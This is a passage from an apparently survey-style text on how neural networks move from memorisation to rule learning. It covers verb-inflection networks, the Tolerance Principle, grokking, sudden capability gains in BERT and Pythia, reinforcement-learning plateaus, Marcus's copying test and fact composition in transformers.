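The networks handled new verbs well, but not uniformly. When a new verb resembled none of the irregular classes, about 90 per cent of the answers had a regular ending, but only about 70 per cent also left the stem intact. New verbs that sounded like vowel-change verbs were as likely to get a vowel change as a regular ending. The best sign of a rule came from the training set. In one simulation, the network trained only on the verb with the largest error in each sample. Some regular verbs were never selected,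 and Jackson and colleagues infer that the network already handled them well.

Plunkett and Marchman's simulations also suggested the critical-mass hypothesis about children. Each new verb adds only a little to a child's vocabulary, but once the vocabulary passes a certain size, the child should start to treat both old and new verbs differently. Marchman and Bates (1994), in *Continuity in lexical and morphological development*, tested this with parents' reports on 1,130 English-speaking children aged 16 to 30 months. The children produced correct irregular forms early on, and the onset of errors such as "goed" fitted the hypothesis. The finding supports a link between vocabulary and generalisation, but it can't show that vocabulary growth is the cause, since children of this age are also developing in many other ways.

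### How many exceptions a rule can survive

The critical-mass hypothesis does not include a figure for how large the vocabulary must be. The linguist Yang (2016) derives one in *The Price of Linguistic Productivity* from a different premise, that learners organise words in whichever way makes them faster to use. Suppose a learner knows N verbs, of which e are exceptions. With a rule, the learner first searches a list of the exceptions, starting with the most common, and applies the rule if the verb isn't there. A regular verb therefore always takes e steps. Without a rule, the learner searches a list of all N verbs, again starting with the most common.

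Yang assumes that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second commonest word occurs half as often as the commonest, and that exceptions are scattered through the ranks. The average number of steps is then:

without a rule: N / H(N)

with a rule: (e/N) × e/H(e) + (1 − e/N) × e

Here H(n) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For 100 verbs, a full list takes 19.3 steps on average. A rule with 20 exceptions is faster, at 17.1 steps, but one with 25 exceptions is slower, at 20.4. Yang shows that the break-even number of exceptions for N verbs is close to N/ln N, which is 21.7 for 100 verbs. He calls this the Tolerance Principle.

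In English, 54 of the 100 verbs that children hear most often are irregular. A child who knew only those 100 should therefore have no productive "-ed" rule. If every later verb were regular, the rule would become worthwhile at about 310 verbs, where N/ln N reaches 54. Learning verbs one at a time can therefore produce a categorical change.

Vocabulary growth can also destroy a rule, because the share of exceptions a rule can tolerate falls from 40 per cent of 10 words to 14.5 per cent of 1,000. Yang gives the example of a pattern with 20 exceptions among 50 words, which is too many. A child who has met only 20 of those words, 5 of them exceptions, should adopt the rule and then abandon it after learning the rest.

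The best evidence for the threshold comes from an experiment by Kathryn Schuler, Yang and Elissa Newport, which Yang describes. They taught children aged five to seven the plurals of nine invented nouns. In one version, five nouns shared an ending and each of the other four had its own; in the other, only three shared an ending. The threshold for nine nouns is 4.1 exceptions, so children should have generalised the shared ending in the first version but not in the second. Nearly all the children in the first group used the shared ending on every new noun, and almost none in the second group used any ending systematically. In both versions, adults used the endings in proportion to how often they had heard them, so the principle does not describe all learners.

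Yang's formula doesn't describe the verb networks either. Their 500 verbs included 90 exceptions, more than the 80 that the formula allows, yet the networks extended the regular ending to most new verbs. In a network, adding one more regular verb strengthens the ending slightly whether or not the vocabulary has crossed a threshold.

Belth, Payne and colleagues (2021), in *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity*, built Yang's threshold into a program that proposes explicit rules and keeps those with few enough exceptions. They ran it on 100 simulated vocabularies of English nouns and verbs, each growing from 50 to 1,000 word forms. It learned the plural "-s" and the exceptionless "-ing" from the smallest vocabularies, but did not consistently learn "-ed" until about 500 word forms. In a separate test on past tenses alone, its accuracy on irregular verbs fell and then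 recovered in a U-shaped curve. Networks without explicit rules also produce this curve, so it is poor evidence of whether a learner uses such rules.

### How many tasks a transformer must see

Researchers now ask a similar question about transformers that must learn a task from examples in their input. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used the same kind of linear-regression problem as Zhang, Singh and colleagues, but added noise and trained on a limited set of formulas, each counting as one task. The transformer received up to 16 pairs of x and y from a single task and had to predict each y from the pairs before it. The researchers drew a fixed number of training tasks in advance, then tested the transformer on new ones.

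The transformer has two good strategies. It can store the training tasks and average their predictions, weighting each task by how well it fits the pairs seen so far. This gives the lowest possible training loss but works badly on new tasks. It can also use ridge regression, a general method for estimating the formula from the pairs, which works as well on new tasks as on the training tasks. The first strategy is rote learning of tasks rather than answers, so the transformer can still handle new examples of a task it has stored.

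In experiments by Raventós and colleagues, a transformer trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved as though it had stored them. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Extra training data for the same set of tasks made the transformer rely more on stored tasks when there were up to about 16,000 of them, but brought it closer to ridge regression when there were about 33,000 or more. With 33,000 tasks, the transformer had already seen roughly 3,900 sequences from each task in the basic training run, so it had plenty of opportunity to store them. It kept to the general method even though storing the tasks would have lowered its training loss.

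The threshold varied with the model, the training settings and the data. In a smaller transformer it was between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks, and making that transformer wider or deeper raised it. Stronger weight decay lowered it, but performance also got worse. Doubling the number of components in x roughly doubled the threshold, which is slow growth because the range of possible tasks expands exponentially with the number of components. Raventós and colleagues are cautious about applying any of this to language, where it is unclear what a task is or how to count tasks.

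Later work suggests that a transformer above the threshold may not keep using the general method. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied regression and two other tasks. In the simplest of the three, the transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next. It can either memorise the urns used in training or estimate the colour proportions from the balls drawn so far. Even with many urns, longer training slowly moved the transformer towards memorising them, contrary to the pattern Raventós and colleagues reported for regression.

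Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between fit and simplicity. They model the transformer's predictions as a mixture of the two strategies, with weights given by

log odds of storing = γ × N^(1−α) × (loss advantage of storing) − (extra complexity of storing)

where N is the number of training steps, and γ and α are constants fitted to the data. They estimate complexity by running file-compression programs on the code and data that each strategy needs, then adjust it with a third fitted constant. Early in training the complexity term dominates, which favours the general method. As N grows, the better fit of the stored tasks counts for more. If α were 0.5, doubling the extra complexity would make the switch to storing take four times as long. More tasks also shrink the loss advantage of storing, which delays the switch further. A short experiment could therefore mistake a very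 slow switch for a permanent preference.

With these three constants, the model closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training, including under conditions not used to fit it. In wider transformers, the complexity penalty was weaker and storing was more common. The model is less convincing as an account of mechanism because it doesn't identify what in training penalises complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues also regard the link they draw between compressed file size and complexity for a transformer as too simple.

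### A race and a limit

Gibson and colleagues found two separate thresholds when they drew all their training sequences from a fixed set of K chains, each with its own transition probabilities between the ten states. With a fixed set, the transformer can identify which chain a sequence belongs to and retrieve the stored probabilities instead of forming an induction head. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this by transferring the internal activity that identifies the chain from one sequence to a second, after which the transformer made predictions for the second sequence from the first sequence's chain.

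| Number of training chains | What the transformer does |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Stores the chains and never generalises to new ones |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | Forms an induction head first, later switches to stored chains |
| Above about 7,000 | Keeps the induction head |

The first threshold comes from a race between memorising the chains and forming an induction head. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, whereas the time needed to form an induction head hardly depends on their number. Whichever circuit starts predicting well first gets more influence over the output and then receives more of the training signal. At 94 chains, some of the 64 runs with different random seeds formed an induction head early, and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

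Two experiments support this explanation. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, even though it didn't change what the transformer could compute. Speeding up memorisation by giving part of the transformer information that identified the current chain raised the threshold tenfold.

The second threshold appears to be a limit on how many chains the transformer can store and retrieve. Nobody can directly observe that a transformer will never switch, so Gibson and colleagues measured how long the switch took for different numbers of chains and estimated that the time would become infinite at about 7,000 chains. A separate extrapolation, from the proportion of chains that transformers had memorised, gave about 5,000.

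The two thresholds may also explain the disagreement over regression and urns. Between the thresholds, a transformer that has generalised will eventually go back to stored tasks, though this can take a very long time, while above the second threshold it should not go back. But the experiment did not use regression or urns, so it can't show which range the earlier transformers were in.

### When the data exceed the network's memory

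*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the storage limit of transformers by training them on random sequences. These contain no pattern to generalise from, so any improvement over guessing has to come from memory. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones. Identifying each token takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the amount a transformer memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A transformer with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 sequences.

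Morris and colleagues then trained transformers on ordinary text, in which general patterns do help. The transformers memorised small datasets. Their loss on new text rose as the size of the dataset approached their capacity, then fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues mention a theory that a transformer without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, and that this leads to generalisation.

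They describe this as the point where grokking begins, but their curve compares separate transformers and doesn't show a late improvement within a single run. The match between capacity and the improvement is still informative because they measured capacity on random sequences before looking at text.

Running out of memory is not the only way to a rule. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on half of the table for modular division and found that some generalised immediately, without memorising first, even though they had room to store all their examples. To find out why, Song and Ye measured how long each transformer took to memorise random answers containing the same amount of information. If f is the share of a transformer's capacity that the data would fill, the time was approximately

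12.07 × e^(11.1f) epochs

A transformer takes about 37 epochs to memorise data that would fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 to memorise data that would fill half. A transformer with twice the capacity it needs to memorise the data can therefore still do so slowly enough that it learns the rule first. Larger transformers memorise the same data much faster, and these are the ones that grok. The size at which memorising became faster than generalising correlated with the size at which grokking began, although there was consistently a gap between the two.

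Song and Ye also extended their formulas to larger tables. The formulas implied that no transformer of any size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. They tested moduli of 197 and 199 and found no size at which all ten seeds showed a delay. This is a good test because they had fitted the formulas only on moduli up to 139. One weakness is that they measured the time to generalise in ordinary training runs, which may also have involved some memorising.

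### Where the comparison with verbs fails

In all these cases, as in modular addition, storing examples gets harder as their number grows, but for different reasons. In Yang's account, searching a list takes longer. In Song and Ye's, memorising takes longer, and in Morris and colleagues', the network runs out of room. The thresholds therefore can't be combined into one general critical mass. The 94 chains, 310 verbs and roughly 33,000 regression tasks are counts of different things, and some of these thresholds change when the network or its training changes.

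Verbs also differ from the modern tasks in having exceptions. However many regular verbs a learner knows, it must still store "went", so a successful learner ends up with both a rule and a list. In regression, every task follows the same rule, and the stored tasks compete with the general method. As a result, a transformer that switches from its induction head to stored chains late in training loses its ability to handle new chains, whereas a child who stops saying "goed" can still add "-ed" to a new verb.

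The experiments also differ in how they vary the data. Plunkett and Marchman added verbs to the training set of a partly trained network, so they could watch a single network change as its vocabulary grew. The studies of regression, urns, chains and memory capacity trained a new transformer on each fixed amount of data. They show that variety affects which solution a transformer reaches, but not that a transformer already relying on stored tasks would switch to the rule if variety gradually increased. The closest modern counterpart to the growing vocabulary is ungrokking, in which a network loses the rule when its training set shrinks.

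## Sudden gains in language-model training

Most of the tasks discussed so far have a single rule, so a network that finds it improves on every example. Ordinary text contains a vast number of regularities, and a language model's training loss averages over all of them. This average usually falls smoothly, apart from rare bumps such as the one that accompanies induction heads. Researchers have therefore had to examine the components of the average to find out whether models trained on text also go through sudden shifts.

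### How many jumps make a smooth curve

Suppose a model has 1,000 equally important skills to learn, and its loss on each one drops over a span of 1,000 training steps. If these drops are evenly spaced over 100,000 steps, the model learns about ten skills every 1,000 steps. The total loss then falls in almost a straight line, with each skill contributing a thousandth of the drop.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed this picture to explain how skills can appear suddenly while the loss curve stays smooth, and Baherwani and colleagues argue that their results support it. But 1,000 skills that all improved slowly throughout training would produce the same straight line, so a researcher has to measure the skills separately to tell the two cases apart.

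Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, do this in two ways. They follow the loss on each example instead of the average. Because one example may depend on several skills, they also divide each change in its loss among different directions of movement in the weights. To a first approximation, each direction's share is

(slope of the example's loss along that direction) × (distance the weights moved along it)

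They then group examples whose loss falls at the same time along the same direction. In a model learning three-digit addition, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed only which digit of the answer was involved. Grouping them by the divided curves also revealed the skill of carrying. The method is better at finding examples that improve together than at showing that they improve suddenly, because it places each "breakthrough" where the slope of a curve changes most, and even a gentle curve has such a point.

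Other measures can reveal a change that the loss curve does not show. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes a model with 3.6 million weights, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. Its output changed from fragments to coherent words without a visible break in the loss. This is weak evidence that the model learned a rule, because a model can memorise words.

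### Grammar in BERT

Stronger evidence comes from BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models on Wikipedia and books and studied attention heads that follow grammatical links. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might connect "nests" to "ugly" and another might connect it to "builds". They measured this syntactic attention by using the heads' attention to guess which words are linked and comparing the guesses with annotated newspaper text.

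They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one detail, such as "The students perform" and "The student perform". The model is right if it scores the acceptable sentence higher, so guessing gets half the pairs right.

In all three seeds, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this fall and then levelled off, and grammatical accuracy began to climb steeply soon afterwards. These abrupt changes also appeared in continuous measures, so a scoring threshold did not cause them.

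This order of events suggests that the attention makes the grammar possible, but across seeds, models with more syntactic attention were not better at language tasks. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training by changing the loss to

word-prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

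| Training | Word-prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing attention to linked words removed the sharp rise in grammatical accuracy, which is good evidence that this attention contributes to the rise. But the suppressed models still did much better than guessing, so they had found other ways to judge some sentences. The penalty also discourages attention to linked words for any purpose. Those are often the most informative words in a sentence, so some of the damage may be unrelated to grammar.

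The timing of the suppression also mattered. In suppressed models, the loss dropped earlier, at about 6,000 steps, when they seem to have adopted a different strategy. Models released from the penalty well before this drop still developed syntactic attention and briefly did better than ordinary models. Models released long after it never showed the spike, and those released during it ended up worst. All the models had the same data and architecture, so whether the shift happens can depend on what the network has already learned.

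### Runs that differ only in seed

The random seed made little difference to when BERT's syntactic attention appeared, but in other tasks it determines which rule a model learns. Zhao and colleagues, whose training runs on addition had split into successes and failures, found a similar split in a grammatical task. They trained small transformers on artificial English sentences, some of which the model had to turn into questions, such as changing "My unicorn does move" to "Does my unicorn move?"

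Two rules for forming questions fit all the questions in the training data. The first, which is correct in English, moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front. The second is simpler and moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The rules give different results for sentences like "My unicorn that does sing can move", where only the first rule produces "Can my unicorn that does sing move?" A model that follows the first rule scores 100 per cent on such test sentences, and one that follows the second scores 0.

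Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most of the 80 runs, each with a different seed, scored 100 per cent, and some scored 0 because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. The runs still formed clusters when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. This is a clear case of gradual training producing qualitatively different outcomes from the same data, although the sentences came from a simple artificial grammar.

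When 10 per cent of the other training sentences had a nested structure that favours the English rule, average accuracy jumped from near 0 to about 80 per cent. Even when all of them had that structure, models trained with some random seeds learned the simpler rule.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the ordinary training loss did not show which runs of a partly reset language model had learned to answer MMLU questions. The 80 runs formed separate clusters in their loss on those questions but only one in their training loss.

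### Attention patterns in Pythia

Researchers can study seeds and timing together in the Pythia models, because the developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Baherwani and colleagues used models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and ten seeds of each size. Their main test was a repetition task. The prompt contains a string that begins with 1 and ends with 9, followed by the same string without its last token, and the model must predict the 9.

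At 160 and 410 million weights, all ten seeds solved the task by the end of training, at step 143,000, but some seeds of the smaller models never did. Larger models solved it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds of the same size. In the run shown in detail, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two neighbouring checkpoints.

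To find out what had changed, the researchers transplanted attention patterns from one checkpoint to another. They took the first checkpoint that solved the task and recorded how each attention head distributed its attention over the prompt. They then ran the previous checkpoint on the same prompt, replacing one head's pattern with the one recorded from the later checkpoint and leaving the weights unchanged. Two of the heads with the largest effects had learned to attend to the previous token and to copy, which are the two parts of an induction head. Transplanting the patterns of the 16 most influential heads together recovered most of the gain.

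The same approach worked on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. In the last task, one head that had attended heavily to the wrong name, "John", moved most of its attention to the right one, "Mary".

These transplants are good evidence that the earlier checkpoint could already use the information and lacked only the right attention. They don't show that the change occurred in those heads' own weights, because a head's attention also depends on what earlier layers compute. The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the test prompt itself, which may exaggerate the recovery.

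It is less certain how sudden the change was. After step 512, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a rise lasting several hundred steps would look instantaneous. The main results also come from a single prompt per task. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several prompts for the repetition task, the same model solved them at different points in training. In the largest models, the prompts shared an average of about six of their 16 most influential heads. The researchers suggest that a model may learn to copy all at once but learn when to copy at different times for different prompts. Scores on a test with many prompts would then rise more gradually than the score on any single prompt.

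### When the pattern is too hard to find

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on two artificial tasks that each have one. In one task, the model receives 16 random bits and must output 16 new ones. Each new bit is the parity of three of the original bits, and the choice of three stays fixed throughout training.

The loss fell in steps. One step coincided with two heads focusing on the bits needed for one output bit, and models trained from different seeds learned the output bits in different orders. With only 16 output bits, the separate steps are visible in the total loss, but thousands of steps could blend into a smooth curve.

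The researchers then varied the length of the input and how much of it each output bit depended on. With 8 input bits, the model learned every version. With 16, it struggled most when each output bit depended on about half of the input. With 32, it almost always failed to learn within 10,000 steps unless each output bit depended on one input bit or on all 32. The number of possibilities may be part of the reason, since there are about 601 million ways to choose 16 bits from 32, but only 32 ways to choose one and one way to choose all 32.

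The other task uses a row of cells that repeatedly change colour. Each cell's new colour depends on its old colour and those of its two neighbours, according to one of 256 tables. The model has to work out from the earlier rows which table applies. The attention pattern is simple, but longer rows made it much harder to find. The plateau lengthened steadily as the row grew from 4 cells to 256, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps.

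Adding a constant to the attention scores of the correct positions removed the plateau in both tasks. The model then began to learn the cell task after about 100 steps, regardless of the row's length. The cell result is more informative because the added constant only directs attention to the right positions, and the model must still learn what to do with the colours. In the parity task, choosing the right bits is most of the rule. Training stopped after 10,000 steps, so neither result shows that the unaided models would never have learned the tasks.

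More attention heads reduced the final loss in both tasks, which fits the finding that larger Pythia models succeed earlier. But all the Pythia models in the study have fewer than a billion weights, and the abilities tested are elementary.

### Searching for grokking in pretraining

The sudden gains in BERT and Pythia are cases of the random-to-rule form. A sudden fall in training loss differs from grokking, which requires a delay between fitting the training examples and generalising. That delay is hard even to define in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model on a large body of text. The model sees most of the text only once, so each batch is new when it arrives and training loss can differ little from held-out loss.

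Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for such a delay in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. They compared ten checkpoints and counted a training text as memorised once its loss had settled at a low level. They found no grokking across the whole model. But when they paired groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions, they found that the loss on the texts settled before accuracy on the questions rose. The delay was longer for texts that the model learned later.

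This is weak evidence of grokking. A low loss on a text doesn't mean the model has memorised it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can settle before the model has seen the text. They also grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, which guarantees that accuracy in each group rises at about that point.

OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The study found that after the loss on a group of texts had settled, the texts' routes through the experts became more alike. This similarity tracked benchmark accuracy closely, while the training loss did not. However, the comparison used no more than ten checkpoints, and with so few, any two quantities that change steadily will appear closely related.

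Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li's group gave each checkpoint extra training before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone. Their study compares grammar questions whose key phrase appears in the training text with questions whose key phrase does not. In "Raymond is selling this sketch", the key phrase is "this sketch". They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps and tested them every 100 steps.

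In the 60-million-weight models, accuracy typically reached 80 per cent on questions with familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before it did on the other questions. The training loss fell smoothly throughout. Five types of grammar question showed this delay, and a sixth that met the selection criteria did not. Dividing the same questions at random did not reproduce the delays, and a continuous measure of the models' preferences generally improved over the same period as accuracy.

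The delay is real, but memorisation may not cause it. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, and the random divisions don't control for that. Muckatira and colleagues also counted a phrase as familiar if it appeared at any time in the 2,000 steps, even if it appeared only after the model had begun to answer correctly. They point out that the training text may have contained other phrases that follow the same grammatical rule. The delay is also far shorter than the roughly 100,000 steps in the best-known case of grokking.

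### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

Many language models later train on their own attempts at problems. The model writes several answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If every attempt fails, training has no successful answers to reinforce.

Learning from reward also starts slowly when successes are rare. Suppose the chance of success, p, depends on a single number z through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of the average reward with respect to z is p(1 − p), so with plain gradient steps, p grows at the rate p²(1 − p)². Going from 0.1 to 1 per cent takes about 905 units of time, but going from 1 to 90 per cent takes only another 121. Reward can therefore stay near zero and then rise sharply even when there is only one number to learn.

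Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, observed such a jump in Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. The task was to write programs for a puzzle game in a notation the researchers invented. Each program had to recognise tapes containing a given sequence of colours. The original model solved none of the problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions did not improve it, and giving partial credit for each test passed soon stopped helping.

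Training succeeded when Sun and colleagues combined the two rewards, giving partial credit during a warm-up and then rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose steeply, and the model eventually solved nearly all of the problems, including 100 kept for testing. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but the model was also failing its training problems during the plateau. This is another case of the random-to-rule form, because the model had no stored answers for a rule to replace.

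Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes work by Yue and colleagues in which trained models did better than the original models with one attempt per problem but worse with many. The puzzle result is a strong counterexample, since the original model had solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each. That model may still have had a tiny chance of success, but going from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding would still be a large change.

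The warm-up failed on a harder type of puzzle from the same game, where the model never produced a complete solution. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several remedies, including more detailed rewards, on a graph-search task that their model had never solved. None of these worked, but the model eventually solved the task when they added easier examples to the training set.

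*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains why practice on easier problems helps a model learn harder ones. A model that gets each step of a solution right 80 per cent of the time solves 11 per cent of ten-step problems but only about one in 7,500 forty-step problems. If practice on the short problems raises its accuracy per step to 95 per cent, it solves 13 per cent of the forty-step problems and can start learning from those. If the next problems instead have 200 steps, it solves only about one in 28,000, and reward on them stays near zero for much longer.

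They prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer that can already carry out each step and has to learn which step comes next. The model improves steadily when problem lengths increase gradually, but large gaps between lengths produce long plateaus that end in sudden jumps. Their experiments on multiplication follow the same pattern, although some plateaus had not ended when training stopped. So in this kind of training, the choice of problems can determine whether a model improves steadily or in jumps.

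## How far the learned rules reach

A network can answer held-out items correctly and still fail on inputs that differ systematically from its training examples. In modular addition, the held-out sums are new combinations of numbers that have already appeared in both positions during training. Harder tests put a digit in a position where it never appeared in training, or require the network to combine facts that appeared only separately. Someone who knows the rule can usually apply it in such cases without more practice.

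### Copying a digit that was always 0

The best-known test of this kind comes from Gary Marcus's *Relations between Variables* (2001). The training examples pair each of the binary numbers 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 with itself. After seeing these examples, people given the input 1111 answer 1111, whereas a layered network trained on them by back-propagation generally answers 1110.

The formula for adjusting each weight explains why:

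change in weight = learning rate × error signal at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

The last input is 0 in every training example, so the weights leaving it keep their random starting values. The last output should also be 0 in every example, so training adjusts its incoming weights only to keep it low. The other three outputs learn to copy, but their errors do not appear in the formula for updating the last output's weights. As an invented example, suppose a network without hidden units ends up with a weight of −1 from each of the first three inputs to the last output, a constant of −3 and an untrained weight of 0.3 from the last input. For 1111 the total is −5.7, which gives an output of 0.003. Adding hidden units does not solve the problem, because the last output still has its own incoming weights, which training adjusts only towards an answer of 0.

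Marcus also tested whether the network just needed practice with the last digit. He trained a network both to copy numbers and to invert them (swapping 1s and 0s), with an extra input indicating which to do. The training for inversion covered all 16 four-digit numbers, so the last digit took both values, but the training for copying covered only numbers that ended in 0. The network still could not copy 1111.

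Marcus accepts that networks can represent rules. A network with one unit per digit could copy 1111 if it had the right weights, but back-propagation does not find them from these examples. Marcus also accepts that 1110 is a mathematically sound answer, since the last digit was never 1 in training.

### The dispute over new inputs

In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), Elman replied to Marcus that "outside the training space" can mean two things. A test may use familiar inputs in an unfamiliar way, or it may contain a feature that was absent from training. Elman put the network failures Marcus had reported in the second group and considered them harmless, because animals have the same limitation. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes, for example, do not develop neurons that respond to them.

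Elman trained a network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language, and tested it on a familiar word in an unfamiliar role. In the 1,000 training sentences, "boy" appeared as a subject but never as an object. After 1,000 and 5,000 training trials, the network's predictions stayed close to the raw statistics, so it did not predict "boy" after "the girl talks to", but by 10,000 trials it did. "Boy" had occurred in many of the same contexts as words like "girl" and "Bob", so the hidden units came to represent it similarly, and the network predicted it as an object too. Gradual training thus took the network from near-rote predictions to a regularity that covers a whole category.

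Marcus answered that this is an easier problem than copying. Many words can follow "talks to", so the network only has to learn which group "boy" belongs to, whereas copying requires a different answer for every input. Marcus trained the same type of network on sentences like "a rose is a rose" and found that it did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Further training on sentences such as "the bee sniffs the blicket" did not help. This weakens Elman's reply, because the network had by then been trained on "blicket", though not in this kind of sentence.

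### Sharing weights between positions

Convolutional networks, a standard design from image recognition, pass the copying test. They apply the same small set of weights at every position, so training that improves the copying of the first digit also improves the copying of the last. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, trained networks on the 16 even five-digit binary numbers and tested them on the 16 odd ones. Over 100 runs, ordinary networks copied an average of 12 per cent of the odd numbers correctly, while convolutional networks copied all of them.

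This network is built on the assumption that all positions follow the same rule, but it still has to learn the rule through training. People seem to make a similar assumption. Mitchell and Bowers point out that people would find the task much harder if every position had its own arbitrary symbols and the output put them in a different order, so that !h*7@ became 8j?:y. The even numbers do not show whether the last digit behaves like the others, so any learner that copies 1111 must get that assumption from something other than the training examples.

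Transformers have part of this structure because they apply the same weights at every position in a text, which helps an induction head copy a token wherever it occurs. Marcus's problem can still arise for a token that never occurs in training, because training then only lowers its score. Ordinary transformers also do not share weights between layers, which limits how they can combine facts.

### Combining facts

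Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The main experiment used 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data included all 40,000 facts individually, as well as two-step questions like "When was Barack's wife born?" that drew on only 95 per cent of the facts. The other 5 per cent appeared only on their own.

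The transformer fitted its training set after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it answered at most 9.2 per cent of new questions about the practised facts correctly. Its accuracy on these questions approached 100 per cent only after roughly 50 times as many steps, a clear case of grokking. On questions about the reserved facts, its accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues decoded the transformer's internal activity and replaced parts of it with activity from other questions. The lower layers look up Barack's wife and pass "Michelle" to the upper layers, which look up when she was born. Because the layers have separate weights, the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact. Storing a fact there reduces training error only if the fact has served as the second step of a practice question. With the reserved facts, the transformer still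 found the intermediate answer, but its upper layers did not contain the second fact.

On questions that compare two entities, such as which is younger, generalisation was again delayed, but this time it extended to the reserved facts. The lower layers look up both ages at the same time and the upper layers only compare them, so one copy of each fact is enough. In a harder version, the training set left out some entities' ages and included only some comparisons between them and entities of known age. The transformer correctly compared 99.3 per cent of pairs whose ages it had never seen, against a third by guessing, and it had inferred most of the missing ages.

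The number of practice questions per fact determined how quickly the transformer grokked composition. With nine questions per fact, memorising everything means storing ten items for each fact, whereas the two-step circuit stores at most two copies of the fact. With 18 questions per fact, accuracy on new questions reached 96.7 per cent before the transformer had finished fitting its training set. Adding entities without changing the number of questions per fact made no difference, so Wang and colleagues argue that the mix of data matters and not its size. This is compatible with the critical dataset size in modular addition, where adding sums also increases the storage that memorising needs relative to the rule.

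The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to let both steps use the same copy of a fact. Wang and colleagues did this by making the last four layers use the same weights as the first four. The transformer then learned to answer questions about the reserved facts, though much later than questions about the practised ones.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, found a limit to this remedy by teaching 2,000 new facts to transformers with shared weights that had already grokked. When a new fact was the first step of a question, the transformer could often find the intermediate answer and complete the second step immediately. When a new fact was the second step, the transformer found the intermediate answer but could not use the new fact without either another long period of training or many more examples. Learning to combine the facts from their original training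 had not given the transformers a general ability to combine facts they learned later.

### Arithmetic from many narrow patterns

Language models can also answer a wide range of problems correctly without using a single procedure for all of them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models (Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, Pythia and GPT-J) answer short problems like 226 − 68. In the smaller Llama model, one hidden unit becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Many other units respond to similarly narrow patterns, such as an even first number.

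Several weak signals can together identify one answer. Suppose one unit favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers from 140 to 165. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also fits the third.

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 units in each of the middle and late layers, or 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough to account for most of the smaller Llama model's arithmetic. They matched 91 per cent of these units to a recognisable pattern. Disabling all the units for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and had less effect on other problems. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a table of memorised answers.

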